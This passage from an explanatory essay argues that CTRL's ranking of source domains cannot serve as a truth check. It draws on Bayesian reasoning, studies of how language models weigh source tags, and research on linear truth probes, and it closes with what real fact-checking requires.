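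where the last factor is the chance that this particular text is true if it comes from c. The defender replaces it with the average over all the claims in c. Suppose a forum has 100 posts on whether the climate is warming, of which 90 correctly say that it is and 10 say that it isn't. The forum's reliability on this question is 0.9. But the 90 posts are all true and the 10 are all false, so 0.9 is right about the forum and wrong about every post in it.

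### When the source would be evidence

A source can still be good evidence. Suppose a reference work takes a side on a yes-or-no question, and is right 90% of the time whichever answer is true. Let π be the probability of the claim before anyone consults the work. If the work asserts the claim, the probability becomes

P(true) = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π))

With π = 0.5, the claim has probability 0.9 and its denial has probability 0.1. These sum to 1 because the work asserted one and not the other. If the claim is surprising, say π = 0.01, its probability is only 0.083, so a claim from a good source can still be improbable.

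This calculation works only if a real document in the domain asserts the claim, but CTRL ranks domains even for sentences that appear in none of them. The calculation also requires a known error rate for that kind of claim, since a source can be more accurate about dates than about medicine. Nobody appears to have published error rates for CTRL's domains, and it is unclear what such a rate would mean for a forum of jokes or ghost stories.

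A source's reliability also does not carry over to imitations of it. Wikipedia's error rate measures mistakes in Wikipedia's articles, not how often CTRL is wrong when it writes in their style. Models can even respond to the name of a source that has no documents. Gao and colleagues made up web addresses, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, and put them in front of the test prompts. The average score of their model trained with web addresses rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model's score barely changed. Because the invented sites had no pages, text from them cannot have caused this small gain.

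A reader who knows the source of a real document does not need the ranking. The ranking could help when the source of a genuine text is unknown, as with an unsigned page that must come from one of three newspapers. It might identify the newspaper, and that newspaper's record on similar claims would then be evidence. But the reader would need to know how often such identifications are correct.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

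Another objection is that Keskar and colleagues underestimate what a language model can learn. They write that CTRL learns only correlations between associations and domains, and has no notion of whether an association is true or false. Later research suggests that models can learn signs of reliability, and perhaps of truth, from text alone.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, further trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about famous people, replacing their names with random aliases. Separate definitions stated which alias referred to whom, and each began with a tag, a random string that stood in for a source. There were two tags, one for definitions that always agreed with the answers to the questions and one for definitions that always disagreed.

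In a second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases. It then answered questions about those aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The second stage contained no questions and answers to show which definitions were right, so the model must have learned to treat the tags differently in the first stage. The effect was small but persisted over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models.

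CTRL's codes also come at the start of a text, so CTRL may have learned more from Wikipedia than from r/conspiracy. But in this experiment, a tag counted as "reliable" if it helped the model predict other training data, and a source that repeats a popular myth can do that too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

In one version of the experiment, each tag was only 95% consistent. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one, following the source even where the training answers contradicted it. All the datasets were artificial, and the researchers have no settled explanation for the effect. In one test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag.

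Sources named in a prompt can also affect a model's answers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. They then attributed each table to a source and measured

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

where A is the answer from the first table. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim of a less credible source could reverse the preference.

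Schuster and colleagues made both answers equally plausible and used fictional people, places, agencies and newspapers, so the models could not have been responding to the truth. When a model favours whatever a "Civil Registry" states, it is applying something like r_c, and the name would help a false claim as much as a true one. Most of the models also rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was offered, although the prompt gave them no way to settle the question.

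Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful authors may share features, such as a formal style, that could let a model group them into a "persona" and extend their truthfulness to new subjects. The researchers trained the language model Alpaca on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from the same test rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered it to 10%.

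Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer to the test's questions, which may explain part of the rise. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the shared features could be spurious, in which case the model learns only how truthful text usually sounds.

Another of their experiments resembles CTRL's design, and the reliability formula does surprisingly well on it. They trained small models on equations, each labeled with the "agent" that produced it. Two agents gave the true answer about 90% of the time, and two about 10%. For a true equation, the two truthful agents would have a combined posterior of 0.9, so the formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For the same equation with the false answer, it gives 0.18, and the two scores sum to 1.

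A ranking of sources can therefore carry information about truth if the sources systematically contradict each other and someone already knows which ones are truthful. Swapping the two reliabilities would turn 0.82 into 0.18 without changing any posterior. CTRL's domains are also much less clearly opposed, as the shared top two domains for global warming suggest.

### Looking for truth inside the model

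Other researchers look for truth in a model's internal state, using a probe. This is a small classifier that they train on the numbers inside the model as it processes statements already labelled true or false. For a list of internal numbers h, a linear probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · h)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The weights w, which the probe learns, are called a truth direction.

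Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how such a direction could arise without labels. They trained small models on artificial texts containing two facts each. The two facts were either both correct or both given random answers, so a model that could recognise an error in the first could better predict the second. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a direction separating true texts from false ones appeared only after about 7,500.

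Results from a larger model, Llama 3 8B, fit this explanation. The model gave the correct completion of a sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. But in the artificial texts, the "true" answer was the one that appeared most often with its subject. If most of the training data repeated a mistake, the truth direction would presumably mark the mistake as true.

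The explanation also assumes that falsehoods cluster in real text, but the evidence is limited. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. Those labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly denies two rumours would count as a pair of false events.

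*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations of them and on question answering, though consistent truth directions appeared only in more capable models. The paper also cautions that the probes may measure something other than truth.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of a model's 32 layers. From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true sentences of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But on sentences with "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 labelled nearly all true sentences false and nearly all false ones true. Such a probe would tend to rate both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

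In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. A truth probe can therefore pass a test that the domain ranking fails, at least for simple facts and when the right layer is chosen. Poulis and colleagues found that the signal was much less reliable when the model had to count or do arithmetic to judge a statement.

Wording also affects truth probes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged their words, and translated them. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a drop in accuracy could not come simply from using an old probe on unfamiliar text. Across ten models, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as perplexity rose. CTRL's script also ranks domains by perplexity, so the truth signal partly depends on the same familiarity of wording that determines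 the ranking.

Some of the altered statements may have been hard to read, because heavy typing errors can hide which city a sentence is about. But translating statements into French or Spanish also made the separation much worse, without raising perplexity. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least robust, so the results from Haller and colleagues give little reason to expect that size alone will solve the problem.

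### Why a truth signal would not repair the ranking

These studies suggest that the remark that CTRL has no notion of true or false is too strong if applied to language models in general. It may still be right about CTRL, a fairly small model from 2019 that nobody appears to have tested with a truth probe. But even a perfect internal signal of truth could affect the domain ranking only through p(x|c), and Bayes' rule can cancel that effect. The table gives invented probabilities, in billionths, for a claim and its denial, assuming only two domains with equal priors.

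| | Under Wikipedia | Under r/conspiracy | Posterior of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Denial | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

The claim is twice as probable as its denial under both codes, perhaps because the model represents it as true. The posterior divides each number by its row total, so this factor of two cancels. A truth signal would affect the posterior only if it were stronger under one code than under the other. Even then, a higher posterior would mean only that the claim was more probable, relative to its denial, under one domain's code than under the other's, and someone would still have to check which domain was right.

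Using the signal requires a probe that reads it directly. The probe needs examples that people have already checked, but not domain codes.

### What checking a claim requires

A checker must first separate the claims in a sentence. The sentence about Proudhon contains at least three: that he wrote *The Poverty of Philosophy*, that it appeared in 1844, and that the word "anarchism" first appeared in it. Some of these could be true and others false. For a quotation or a line of fiction, the checker must also decide who, if anyone, is asserting what.

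The evidence has to come from outside the model. A library catalogue is enough to check the authorship and the date, which it gives as Marx and 1847. The origin of the word is harder to check because it requires searching older texts, where a single earlier use would refute the claim. A document that supports a claim may itself be wrong, so it also matters how its author could have known and how often that kind of source contains that kind of error.

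Additional documents support a claim further only if they are independent. In the earlier calculation, one source with 90% accuracy raised the probability of a surprising claim from 0.01 to 0.083. A second independent source would raise it to 0.45, and a third to 0.88. If the second and third had copied the first, it would stay at 0.083. A checker therefore has to find out where each author got the information, not just count how many documents agree.

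The checker should also look for evidence that the claim is false. Searching only for pages that name Proudhon as the author of *The Poverty of Philosophy* would find pages that make the same mistake. A search for the title alone would quickly show that Marx wrote it.
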